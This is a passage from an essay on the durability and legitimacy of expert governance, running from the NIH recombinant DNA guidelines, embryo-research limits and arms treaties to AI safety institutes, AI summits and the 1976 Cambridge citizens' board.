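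In 2018, some commenters on the plan warned that the guidelines protected the committee's functions better than a charter would. NIH (2019) replied that agencies routinely use charters to define what such committees do. Six years later, the members learned by email that their committee was ending, according to a news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* dates the termination to June 2025 and cites a federal database that lists cost-cutting as the reason. The members met for the last time that September.

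The commenters were right that a charter gave the committee little protection, but the guidelines would not have given it much more. NIH took eight months to publish a notice, consider 43 comments and remove the committee from the guidelines. The main difference is that changing the guidelines gave critics a chance to object in 2018, before NIH decided.

NIH is now replacing the guidelines too. It announced a review in September 2025, twenty days before the committee's last meeting, and consulted the public through six regional listening sessions and an online portal. The draft, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), covers natural microbes that cause human disease, toxins and prions as well as genetically modified organisms. NIH (2026) also published a comparison of the old and new rules, which shows how the draft would redistribute the work:

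- One member of a local biosafety committee could approve some low-risk experiments for the whole committee.
- Local committees could lower the containment for moderately dangerous microbes without asking NIH.
- NIH would still have to approve the first request to lower containment for the most dangerous ones.
- Institutions would have to post all their incident reports online.
- Genetically modified plants would no longer be covered.

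The principle of matching containment to risk would therefore survive, while the special status of recombinant DNA would mostly disappear. This fits the Asilomar organisers' description of their risk rankings in 1975 as provisional. The rules would still cover all relevant research at an institution with any NIH funding, whoever paid for it, but not companies that take none. The gap in coverage that worried senators in 1977 therefore remains, and NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage such organisations to comply voluntarily.

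NIH planned to publish the final policy in the fall of 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The policy takes effect six months after publication, so the old guidelines should stay in force until at least June 2027, about 51 years after they were first issued.

### The 14-day limit and the research-subject rules

Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has not changed since Parliament passed it in 1990, even though Parliament extensively revised the rest of the law in 2008. In 2010 a new government proposed to abolish the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and divide its work among other bodies. It dropped the plan in 2013 after most respondents to a consultation opposed it.

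Australia and Canada also put the limit into law, China adopted it in research guidelines, and by 2016 at least a dozen countries had some version of it. Other governments could adopt a limit stated in days without creating a regulator like Britain's or agreeing with the Warnock committee's reasoning.

For its first 25 years, the 14-day limit on embryo research hardly restricted scientists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Researchers then had a concrete reason to want it changed, since they know little about the third and fourth weeks of development, when the heart and nervous system begin to form and many pregnancies fail.

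In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, took growing embryos past 14 days off its list of prohibited research without proposing a new limit. It called for public discussion and said that reviewers could consider such projects where they were legal and had broad public support. Growing an embryo past 14 days is still a crime in Britain.

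The society's decision allows an unusually clean comparison between a voluntary limit and the same limit in law. The voluntary limit changed five years after it began to obstruct research. The British statute is still unchanged ten years after that obstruction began, although the regulator, the HFEA, backed an extension to 28 days in November 2024. The Health Council of the Netherlands had done the same a year earlier. Supporters of 28 days point out that scientists can study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies. Opponents worry that if Parliament moves the limit as soon as scientists reach it, nobody will believe in the next one. Parliament does not appear to have taken up the proposal.

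The statute could also become less important without any amendment. Scientists can now make structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and the British limit was not written with these models in mind. If the models become good enough, researchers may be able to study the third week of development without using anything the law counts as an embryo.

The American rules on research with human subjects have lasted since 1981, although the commission that inspired them dissolved in 1978. Officials can rewrite the rules because they are regulations, but they would need Congress to abolish the review boards, which the National Research Act requires at institutions that apply for federal health research grants. Officials substantially revised the Common Rule in 2017. *2024 Announcements & News Releases* (2024), from OHRP, the federal office that oversees the system, lists a further rule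 in October 2024 to bring older sections into line.

In 2025 the government removed much of the expertise around these rules when it terminated the health secretary's advisory committee on human research protections and dismissed the oversight office's director, Molly Klote, after six months. Defino (2025) reported in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* that Klote's dismissal disrupted a planned study of the revised Common Rule. The rules remained in force, and the office was still publishing guidance on training and incident reports in OHRP's *April/May Newsletter* (2026). Hospitals and universities employ the people who do most of the daily work, so the system can keep running for some time with little direction from Washington, though any decline in its quality would take longer to notice.

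### Two treaties

The ABM Treaty took effect in October 1972 and mostly worked as intended. Neither country built a defence of its whole territory, and the United States closed its only permitted site in 1976 after a few months of full operation. The clearest violation was a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the United States found by satellite in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

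The treaty ended because President George W. Bush wanted a defence against a small attack by a country such as North Korea and considered an agreement with the defunct Soviet Union out of date. On 13 December 2001 he gave the required six months' notice, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. He did not ask Congress for approval, and a court dismissed a lawsuit by 32 members of the House who argued that he should have.

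By 2017 the United States had deployed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. The treaty had allowed 100, but only around a single site and not to defend the whole country. Russia reacted mildly to the withdrawal at first, but President Putin later cited it as the reason for developing new nuclear weapons that could evade American defences, much as the specialists of the 1960s would have predicted.

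The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted longer but has been less well obeyed. It took effect in March 1975 and now has nearly 190 members. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a vast weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, at first found this plausible, but he later led the investigation that traced the deaths to the facility. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the illegal programme in 1992.

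Satellite images can show a radar the size of a large building, but not whether a laboratory is making vaccines or weapons. Governments tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

Weak enforcement may have helped the convention survive. A government that wants to cheat can do so more safely as a member, since leaving would attract suspicion. The ABM Treaty was harder to violate secretly, so a government that wanted missile defences had to leave. The number of years a treaty has been in force is therefore a poor measure of how much it restrained its members.

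The convention was still of some use. The United States destroyed its stocks, and in 1990 Congress made it a crime for anyone in the country to develop biological weapons. Other bodies also relied on the convention. In June 1982 the RAC decided not to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons, because it thought the convention already did so. When Johnson reported this decision, Soviet scientists were secretly using genetic engineering to develop such weapons.

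### Bodies that presidents and ministers created

Five general bioethics commissions served the American government between 1974 and 2017. Wolf, Charo and colleagues, in *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, note that Congress created the first two and presidents created the other three. Those created by Congress lasted about four and three years, and those created by presidents lasted about five, eight and eight, so being established by statute did not make a commission last longer. Congress had intended its commissions to be temporary. Presidents kept theirs going for most of their time in office, and the next president then let them expire or closed them.

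Congress also tried to set up a more permanent body, but the statute made it fragile. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised an expert committee. When a seat on the committee fell vacant, the legislators could not agree on whom to appoint, and the committee's work stopped. The effort lasted from 1988 to 1990.

People with very different politics have asked presidents to restore a bioethics commission. In 2022, Wolf and colleagues, a working group convened by the leaders of the National Academy of Sciences, asked President Biden for one that could address pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bring Back the President's Council on Bioethics* asked President Trump for one modelled on Bush's Council, and accused Obama's commission of mostly approving what Obama had already decided. As far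 as is known, neither appeal succeeded. Each side would probably distrust the commission the other wanted, so a president has little to gain by appointing one.

The committee closures of 2025 went far beyond bioethics. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that strongly opposes them, counted 75 of the health department's 273 advisory committees (27%) as terminated. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reported that more than 100 science-focused committees were affected across the government.

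A committee can also survive in name only, because a law that requires it to exist does not ensure that it meets or that its members are experts. The FDA recommended closing its committee on communicating risks to the public, but needed Congress's approval, so the committee formally remained as "administratively inactive". The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., kept the committee that recommends vaccines but replaced all its members.

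AI safety institutes have so far changed their names and aims rather than closing. Britain's institute, which began under a Conservative government in 2023, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after Labour took office. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to test models and guard against burdensome foreign regulation. In December 2025 the international network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name.

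Both institutes kept testing whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. This work suited the new governments because it also served national security. Britain's institute had also recruited technical staff who would have been hard to replace, which gave ministers another reason to keep it. But neither institute was founded under its own statute, and three years is too short to tell how well they would survive a government that saw no use for them.

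### Four explanations for durability

| Result | Institutional basis | In force | Cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Funding condition | 1976 to present | Reassurance about safety, then a wish to cover all biohazards |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, later NExTRAC | Agency charter | 1974–2025 | The FDA's overlapping role, then cost-cutting |
| American research-subject rules | Regulation backed by a statute | 1981 to present | Periodic revision |
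| British 14-day limit | Statute with a regulator | Passed in 1990; still in force | None yet |
| ABM Treaty | Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States wanted missile defences |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Treaty without inspections | 1975 to present | None to its ban |
| American bioethics commissions | Statute (two), executive order (three) | 1974–2017, with gaps | Deadlines and changes of president |
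| British and American AI safety institutes | Ministerial and executive decisions | 2023 to present | New governments with different priorities |

An arrangement's legal form matters mainly because it determines who must act to end it. A president alone could end the ABM Treaty or a bioethics commission. NIH has to publish a proposal and read the comments before it changes its guidelines. Only Parliament can change the 14-day limit, and the government would have to find time for a bill on a subject that divides its own members. The contrast between the British statute and the stem cell society's guidelines supports this explanation. But legal form cannot explain why people with the power to end an arrangement left it in place, as they did with the NIH guidelines for half a century.

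How much powerful people and institutions had to give up explains more of the cases. American leaders gave up biological weapons they hardly wanted, while Soviet leaders, who did want them, broke the Biological Weapons Convention. Biologists had little trouble keeping to the 14-day limit on embryo research when they could not grow embryos that long. NIH relaxed its guidelines when they were slowing research and no harm had appeared. The ABM Treaty lasted while missile defence seemed futile and ended when an American president wanted to build missile defences.

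The research-subject rules are the main exception. Complying with them takes universities and drug companies a great deal of time and money, and researchers have complained about them for decades. The rules may have lasted because the burden is spread over thousands of institutions, while any official who abolished them would take the blame for the next scandal like Tuskegee.

If results last mainly because governments give up little to maintain them, longevity is a poor sign of a council's influence. Such a government probably also gave up little by adopting the policy and might have adopted it without expert advice, as with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. A council that persuades a government to give up something it values may make more difference to policy, but the next government will have a stronger reason to reverse the decision.

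Keeping expert staff seems to help a rule work and adapt more than it helps the rule survive. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted with a support unit of only a few people, and the NIH guidelines outlived their committee, the RAC. But the RAC's vote in 1982 helped keep those guidelines mandatory when a prominent scientist wanted to make them optional. Staff may also press for change, as the HFEA is doing. An experienced regulator is better placed than a legislature to notice that a rule no longer fits the science.

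Public support is the hardest explanation to test, because people rarely express an opinion on an old rule until someone proposes to change it. Revulsion at germ weapons probably protects the rules on them, and the memory of Tuskegee probably protects the rules on research with human subjects. The limits on missile defence had no such protection in December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, when few Americans would have objected to a new defence of their country.

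The proposal for a 28-day limit may help distinguish between these explanations. The 14-day limit now hinders researchers, and the expert regulator no longer defends it. If it survives a serious attempt to change it, the most likely reasons will be public support and the difficulty of passing a new law.

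## Objections to the legitimacy of expert councils, and the replies

Nobody elected the scientists who met at Asilomar or Pugwash, so voters cannot hold them responsible in the way British voters could hold members of Parliament responsible for a vote on a 28-day limit for embryo research. Critics have also objected to what such councils discuss, what their members stand to gain, how their organisers choose participants and how few countries have a real say. Some governments and organisers have responded by bringing in more people, most thoroughly in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976.

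### Questions left off the agenda

The organisers of Asilomar confined the 1975 meeting to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The historian Charles Weiner, who built an archive on the controversy at MIT, complained that they had concentrated "on the means, not the ends" (quoted in Stevens and Newman, *Asilomar déjà vu?*, 2025).

Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut developed this objection in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015). They argue that scientists first reduce a question to the risks they understand best, which obliges everyone else to defer to them. People who raise other concerns then appear not to understand the science. By the time a government acts, it is choosing among ways to do the research safely, and nobody is asking whether society wants the results.

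The critics' main example is genetically modified crops. The scientists at Asilomar did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. When companies began selling modified crops, farmers, consumers and governments fought over biodiversity, patents and food security, none of which had been on the agenda in 1975. Protesters destroyed research plots, and the dispute reached the World Trade Organization.

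The example shows that excluding a question does not settle it, but not that discussing it in 1975 would have helped. Commercial crops were about twenty years away, and molecular biologists had no special knowledge of farming or trade.

*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) adds that self-regulation may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually produces "reactive distrust". *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes an example from 1981, when a biotechnology company wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge, Massachusetts. A local politician asked the company's scientists how residents were supposed to feel about something that had frightened scientists themselves five years earlier. This exchange suggests a different cause for the distrust, because the politician recalled the scientists' warning and did not mention anything they had left out.

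Paul Berg, the meeting's chief organiser, defended the narrow agenda. Blue and Hogan report that he thought Asilomar succeeded because the participants discussed plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. The later history of embryo research supports his view, since official commissions with much more time could not agree on the moral questions.

Berg's reply justifies holding a narrow meeting, but somebody still had to take up the other questions. Senator Kennedy's 1975 bill would have created a commission for them, but it died in the House. The President's Commission did not report on the genetic engineering of people until 1982. Weapons received even less attention. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in those years, recalls in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* that people worried about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.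 Soviet scientists were already trying to use genetic engineering in weapons. A meeting in California could hardly have stopped them, though it might have prompted Western governments to look for such work earlier.

### Researchers as judges of their own work

Scientists who set the rules for their own experiments have a reason to keep the rules light. In 1974 David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, told an audience at MIT that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too restrictive. The quotation comes from Stevens and Newman, critics of the biotechnology industry, who quote only fragments of the talk. Even so, it is the best evidence that at least one organiser wanted to forestall legislation from the start. It is consistent with the organisers' request for supervision by NIH, because a biologist could welcome rules from the agency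 that funded him and still fear rules from Congress.

Whether self-interest distorted the rules matters more than what the organisers felt. One test is to compare the scientists' proposals with the rules chosen by people who had less at stake. NIH made the rules stricter after hearing from outsiders, and the citizens' board in Cambridge made them slightly stricter again. The scientists' original proposals were therefore probably too lenient by the standards of the time, but not wildly so.

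Blue and Hogan consider the conflict of interest much worse in AI. Publicly funded researchers led the 1975 meeting, whereas many of the people behind the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 had a financial stake in the technology. Blue and Hogan quote Berg's 2008 warning that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-government. They also argue that the principles drew attention to speculative future dangers and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance. Prominent researchers on those harms, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, were not at the 2017 meeting.

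Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, describes a wider pattern of "ethics-washing", in which companies adopt the language of ethics to deflect criticism and regulation without changing what they do. The number of prominent statements of AI principles rose from two in 2014 to 16 in 2018, and few of them were binding.

The claim that the 2017 principles strengthened industry's control is hard to confirm, because Blue and Hogan do not identify a law that the principles blocked or weakened. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the meeting, has since campaigned for a pause and a ban that would cost AI companies a great deal. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are a better example of industry control, because each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, and California's law still lets it do so.

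Defenders of self-regulation reply that a council without developers would often be guessing, because developers know things nobody else does. In 1975 the people who worked with laboratory bacteria knew best how to weaken them, and today only AI companies have test results from models they have not released.

Scientists can share their knowledge as witnesses without having a vote. Congress let researchers hold only five of the National Commission's eleven seats, and Parliament barred embryo researchers from chairing the British regulator, but both bodies could still consult as many scientists as they liked. This arrangement would be weaker in AI, because a company that loses its seat may stop sharing what it knows unless the law requires it to.

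### Closed doors and selected members

A private group that chooses its own members may end up serving one side without outsiders noticing. Many Americans suspected this of Pugwash, and in May 1961 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a study claiming that communists had exploited the conferences. The suspicion was partly justified, because the Soviet government selected and briefed the Soviet scientists who attended. But the study focused on Cyrus Eaton, who had paid for the early meetings, and on Bertrand Russell, rather than on what the scientists had discussed.

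Eaton was easy to attack because he had compared the FBI to the Gestapo on American television in 1958 and received the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Since 1955 he had invited writers, teachers and diplomats to his house in Pugwash to discuss world problems, and he regarded the scientists' conference as part of the same series. He wanted the scientists to admit people from other fields and to endorse Soviet disarmament proposals, but they refused.

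In June 1960 the scientists' committee decided to write "a true history of Pugwash" to correct the impression that Eaton had founded their movement. Joseph Rotblat's official history, published in 1962, traced the conferences to scientists' activism alone and reduced Eaton's part to money and logistics.

The leaders also adjusted the record of the first conference, counting 22 participants when 23 took part. Rotblat and Russell agreed with Eric Burhop, a left-wing Australian physicist, to leave him off the official list so that the meeting would look more moderate. The 22 included a law professor and a psychiatrist, so not all of them were natural scientists. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist and Soviet committee member, pointed out that if Eaton was misrepresenting the conferences, so were the scientists when they presented them as meetings of scientists only.

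Supporters of Pugwash can reply that privacy allowed rivals to speak freely. At the 1967 conference, a Soviet scientist argued against a Soviet military official, which would have been much harder to do in public. The break with Eaton also had a practical purpose. The Ford Foundation had refused to fund a conference, partly because it considered Pugwash too political, and American officials were unlikely to listen to a group they took for a Soviet front.

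This is a good defence of keeping conversations confidential, since the participants needed to know that nobody would quote them. But it doesn't justify the organisers in shortening the list of those present or playing down the role of their first patron. Anyone trying to judge the group's independence in 1962 would have wanted accurate information on both points.

Meeting in public does not prevent partisan selection, however. The President's Council on Bioethics met in public, but in February 2004 the Bush administration replaced two members, the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May, who had both voted in 2002 to allow regulated research on cloned embryos. Two of the three new members were political scientists who had publicly expressed conservative views on abortion or embryo research, and the third was the neurosurgeon Ben Carson. Blackburn said the White House had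 removed her because she disagreed with it, and more than a hundred bioethicists signed a letter of protest.

Leon Kass, the chairman, denied that politics had influenced the appointments. He said the Council was moving from reproduction and genetics to subjects such as the brain. That explanation fits the choice of Carson better than the choice of the other two. If all three newcomers had sided with the majority in the earlier vote and everyone else had voted as before, the result would have been 13–5 instead of 10–7.

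An elected president is entitled to choose his advisers, and voters can judge him for his choices. But Bush had asked this Council to explain competing moral positions, so its value depended on having able members on each side. The National Research Act handled membership better in one respect, because it specified the mix of professions before anyone knew how particular members would vote.

### Who is heard at the AI summits

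The AI summits have grown from 29 signatories at Bletchley Park to 91 in New Delhi, counting international organisations, but a government can sign a declaration it had little influence on. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, describe a "participation paradox" in which campaign groups and academics are increasingly invited to speak but remain largely excluded from setting the agenda and making decisions.

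According to Hickok and colleagues, the Indian government set up working groups for the New Delhi summit, accredited outside events and opened the summit to the public. More than 400 people attended a side event that Hickok and colleagues helped organise. But they report that the organisers kept civil society groups out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives, and that nothing connected the discussions at the side events to the officials negotiating the declaration. Hickok and colleagues also object that the declaration neglected human rights and included no way to track whether anyone kept the voluntary commitments.

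Researchers and campaigners from poorer countries also often struggle to pay for travel, and Hickok and colleagues worry that fewer of them will attend when the series returns to Europe in 2027. Biologists' meetings have a similar problem. Kosmehl's *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (2025), a campaigner's account of the anniversary meeting, reports that several people from poorer countries attended but none had helped to organise it or plan its working groups.

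The main counterargument is that wider summits lose their focus on severe risks. The declarations became vaguer as the number of signatories rose, and the New Delhi declaration did not mention frontier AI. A government without an advanced AI industry may reasonably care more about getting access to the technology than about limiting it.

The order of events weakens this argument. France, a rich country with a leading AI company, broadened the agenda before India did, and the United States turned against global governance of AI after a change of president. So the summits would probably have lost much of their focus even with the original guest list. The small group at Bletchley also didn't use its focus to set any limits on companies.

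Poorer countries also have a direct interest in reducing severe risks. An engineered pandemic would reach them even if they had not built the AI that helped someone make it, and many have fewer hospitals to cope with it. Letting their representatives help set the agenda could therefore bring attention back to severe risks, but no summit has tried this on a large enough scale to show whether it works.

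### The Cambridge citizens' board

In early 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of physical containment, for recombinant DNA research. It announced a public meeting about the construction in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and on 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, put the dispute on its cover. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, had fought Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called a public hearing for 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines.

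The city council held a second hearing in July. It then voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to organise a review board.

Sullivan (1976) explained his choice of members in a letter to the council. He rejected a board with supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a board of biologists, since biologists were the people who disagreed, and he doubted that he could find any who had not made up their minds. Instead he chose nine residents:

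- the city's health commissioner, who was to chair the board
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a structural engineer
- a nun who worked as a secretary at a hospital
- a member of a neighbourhood organisation
- Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University

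Sullivan asked the board to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants with his approval, request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT, and ask for the plans of their laboratories. The members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They saw themselves as a citizens' court, in which the research had to be proved safe beyond reasonable doubt.

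The board reported at the turn of the year and unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. *One city's concern*, a newspaper report from February 1977, adds that the members thought neither the risks nor the benefits were properly known. Their standard of proof, taken literally, would then have required a ban. In practice they dealt with uncertainty as the scientists at Asilomar had, by requiring containment. Their instructions covered only public health, so they also left out what they called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering. Narrow agendas are therefore not limited to meetings of scientists.

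On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Vellucci voted with the others but filed a statement of his opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) shows how far the city departed from the national rules.

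| Subject | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with NIH support | Everyone in the city |
| Host bacteria in a P3 laboratory | Ordinary or weakened, depending on the DNA | Always weakened (EK2 or better) |
| Experiments that needed more than P3 with EK2 | Mostly allowed in suitable facilities | Banned |
| University biohazards committees | Required | Also had to include technicians and an outsider whom the city approved |
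| Experiments for which NIH later relaxed the rules | Researchers could use the lower level | A city committee had to approve them |
| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day and possible closure of the laboratory |

The city also required safety training and a written manual. Universities had to try to check whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines, and had to report any unusual illness.

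The biologist with the mixed chicken DNA could still do her experiment in Cambridge at P3 with EK2. If she first purified a single harmless gene, the city removed the option of P3 with EK1, leaving only P2 with EK2. The city banned the equivalent experiment with monkey DNA, but hardly anyone in the country had the facilities to do it.

### What the board changed

The board did change the rules. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the ordinance prohibited experiments that NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." The board also added technicians and community members to university committees, which the scientists had not proposed.

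The board's effect on whether the research went ahead is less clear. Most councillors had supported only a temporary halt, and they might have lifted it without citizens' advice. But Vellucci wanted a ban, and the July vote had been close. A unanimous verdict from nine residents with no stake in the experiments made it much easier for the other councillors to reject his proposal, so the board may have helped the researchers who resented it.

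The verdict is also some evidence against the charge that self-interest had corrupted the national rules. But the board was not fully independent of scientists, since it started from the NIH guidelines and relied on scientists for most of its technical information. A group that had started without the guidelines might have produced something quite different.

Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, argues that historians and activists mythologized Cambridge as a model of public participation, and that it was less revolutionary than they made it sound. One of those historians, Krimsky, had sat on the board. Most of the ordinance repeats or tightens national rules, which supports Leber. But the argument applies less well to the ordinance's reach, because Cambridge regulated private companies when Congress would not.

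That difference became important in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in the city. By then the oversight committee was losing members, and in 1978 the council had accidentally repealed the ordinance. Scheffler found that Biogen helped to revive the oversight system. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but persuaded the city not to require a new permit every year. It had considered nearby cities without such rules and decided that Cambridge was safer for its investment because the political battle there was over. The council passed the revised ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci opposed.

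Other towns copied Cambridge, and by 2024 the Boston area had 90 local rules on recombinant DNA. Banks and landlords asked for proof that a company had a permit, and an industry association promoted model ordinances. The rules spread partly because they suited the companies they governed, so they are weaker evidence of citizens' power than they first appear.

The City of Cambridge's current code, *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), still requires all users in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, including any later revisions or substitutes. When NIH replaces the guidelines, the new rules should therefore apply to private companies in Cambridge that take no federal money.

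### Later attempts to include more people

In 2000 Alexander Capron, who had directed the President's Commission, brought many of the original participants back to Asilomar, along with historians, ethicists, social scientists and officials, to discuss whether scientists could and should repeat the 1975 agreement. According to his later essay in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the consensus was that the first meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety. Blue and Hogan add that the participants thought the old model no longer suited genetics, because opinions had polarised and many scientists now had commercial interests.

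The review supported Berg's explanation of the 1975 agreement and the critics' doubts about repeating it. It changed no rules, since nobody had requested any. Later organisers invited more ethicists and lawyers, including to the 2015 Napa meeting on gene editing, but a small group still chose the participants and wrote the conclusions. Capron argued that year that a group dominated by scientists was too self-interested and unrepresentative for such questions.

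Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed a more permanent remedy in 2018, a global observatory for gene editing. It would collect ethical and political views from around the world, analyse where they differed and hold regular meetings. Jasanoff and her co-authors had found that most public consultations happen once, with a fixed agenda, and rarely reach poor or marginal groups, and the observatory was meant to avoid this weakness. Supporters have since set up a version of it. It has no authority over research, and no government is known to have changed a decision because of it. An observatory might still help a legislature by showing that a claimed "broad societal consensus" does not exist.

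Citizens' juries give a small group of people several days to hear evidence and reach a conclusion. In Britain in 2022, a jury of 21 people with experience of genetic conditions discussed whether the government should ever consider legalising the editing of embryos to prevent serious disease. Seventeen said it should, on certain conditions, and four disagreed. Parliament has not changed the law. The organisers had chosen people whom the technology might affect, so the vote is weak evidence of what the wider public would have concluded.

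Organisers have tried similar methods with AI. During the Bletchley summit in 2023, the British campaign group Connected by Data convened a panel of 11 members of the public, who attended events outside the summit and wrote recommendations. The panel had no part in the negotiations, and nothing in the summit's declaration is known to have come from its members.

The same year, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They used the results to train an experimental model. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used in training its public models. Public participation changed a small decision, but the company alone chose which suggestion to accept. In Cambridge, by contrast, the elected council had already stopped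 the research and was waiting for the board's answer, so the universities could not choose which recommendations to accept.
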